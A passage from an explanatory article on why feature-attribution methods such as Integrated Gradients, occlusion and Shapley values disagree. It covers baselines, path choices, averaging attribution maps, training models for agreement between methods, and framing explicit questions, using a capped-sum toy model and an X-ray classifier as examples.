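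The study also includes a more controlled comparison of pairs of methods that differ in only one respect. Some recent methods replace the straight path of Integrated Gradients with a curved one that an image generator produces. Kavak and Wachinger compared these curved paths with straight ones between the same endpoints. With the generator PixelDiT, the curved path did better on monotonicity correlation in all six combinations of dataset and network, while the straight path did better on class similarity in all six. Because the two metrics ranked the paths in opposite order every time, a larger sample would not resolve the disagreement.

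### When a disagreement tells you something about the model

Sarpong and Commey propose that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a definition of absence, a baseline, a path and a way of disturbing the input. Otherwise, the disagreement reflects those choices. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and use features of the same size, then comparing baselines and definitions of absence, and estimating each method's approximation error by running it with more computation. They consider a difference substantive only if it remains after these checks.

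Such checks matter for the capped sum, where changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) makes Integrated Gradients give both inputs zero, because the output is already 1 at the baseline. Feature size also matters. If both crosses count as a single feature, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all give it a score of 1 and no longer disagree. Large regions may therefore hide a disagreement about how to divide the credit within them.

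But the rule is too broad. For the uncapped sum $x_1 + x_2$, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all give (1, 0.5). Each method's choices are the same as before, so those choices alone can't explain why the scores differed for the capped sum. They differed because the cap makes the effect of one cross depend on the other. Kavak and Wachinger make this point for paths in general. If a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, every path between the same endpoints gives the same scores, so if two such paths give different scores, the inputs must interact.

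A strict reading of the rule would also leave methods little room to disagree. Sarpong and Commey hold that five choices determine an attribution, and the rule fixes four of them. The fifth is the quantity that methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation preserve as they pass scores back through the network. Two exact calculations that shared the other four choices would often be identical, and a remaining difference could easily be a software fault, like the one Lee and colleagues found in Captum.

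In a real classifier, two maps may differ because of an interaction, erratic outputs on an unfamiliar baseline image, or too few samples. Changing one choice at a time helps to separate these causes. In Kavak and Wachinger's results, replacing a black baseline with a single noise baseline, with a straight path, lowered the deletion score from 0.264 to 0.127. Straightening the path with PixelDiT did not consistently lower the score. The baseline therefore probably accounts for most of the effect that earlier papers credited to curved paths.

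### Averaging, training for agreement or stating the question

Some researchers combine the maps of several methods into one. The combined map may be more stable than the individual maps, but that doesn't make its scores meaningful. For the capped sum, averaging the four answers in the first table gives (0.48, 0.15). These scores don't predict the effect of any particular change, and they add up to 0.63, so they don't divide the full increase. Adding a fifth method would also change the average.

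Averaging makes more sense when every map estimates the same quantity. Expected Gaussian IG averages over noise baselines, so its scores divide up the difference between the output for the image and the average output for noise. Using 16 noise images instead of one lowered the deletion score from 0.127 to 0.090.

Schwarzschild and colleagues change the model instead. They add a term to the training objective that rewards agreement between two methods, here the gradient and Integrated Gradients:

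$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\big[\mu\, s + (1-\mu)\, p\big]$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual training loss, $s$ is the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, $p$ is their ordinary correlation, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are weights. The paper prints a plus sign before the second part, which would reward disagreement. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that the two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, it rose from 56% to 79%.

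Training the network for agreement between methods lowered its accuracy, though by less than two percentage points in the example that Schwarzschild and colleagues highlight. They also checked that the methods weren't agreeing on nonsense. After they added random features to data on electricity, LIME ranked one of them in its top five in 9.1% of cases for the network trained for agreement, compared with 11.8% for an ordinary network. All the experiments used small tables with six or seven features, so they don't show that the approach would work for photographs.

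The extra term made the networks closer to linear, but this alone didn't explain the agreement, because another technique that made them similarly linear hardly improved agreement. One reason may be that some methods give different scores even for linear models. For $x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 0.5), the gradient is (1, 1) and the Integrated Gradients scores are (1, 0.5).

Training for agreement between attribution methods may suit a bank that is about to build a model and wants its explanations to depend less on the choice of method. It doesn't help an engineer explain a classifier that a hospital already uses, because a retrained classifier might rely on different evidence. Even if its maps agreed, they would not show which of the original classifier's maps was right.

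Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question first and then answering it by running the model many times. For example, someone might ask how faint the first cross in the capped sum could become before the output changed. Lowering $x_1$ step by step shows that the output stays at 1 until $x_1$ drops below 0.5. Occlusion also gives $x_1$ a score of 0.5, but that score is the fall in output when the cross is removed, and the map doesn't mark it as a threshold. For the hospital, the question might be how much the pneumonia score would fall if the cross were missing and everything else stayed the same. The engineer must still decide what should fill the gap, but that choice is now explicit, and trying several fills would show whether it matters.

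When a study does use maps, Sarpong and Commey want it to report ten items, including the output, the feature size, the baseline and the meaning of absence. A reader can then work out which question the map can be used to answer. The list doesn't help an engineer decide which question to ask, and the engineer may be looking at maps precisely because nobody has thought of the cross yet. Disagreement between methods does less harm then, because each highlighted region is a possible cause to test by editing the X-ray. A second method may add a region that the first one missed, but testing its regions also means making more edits that turn out to change nothing.
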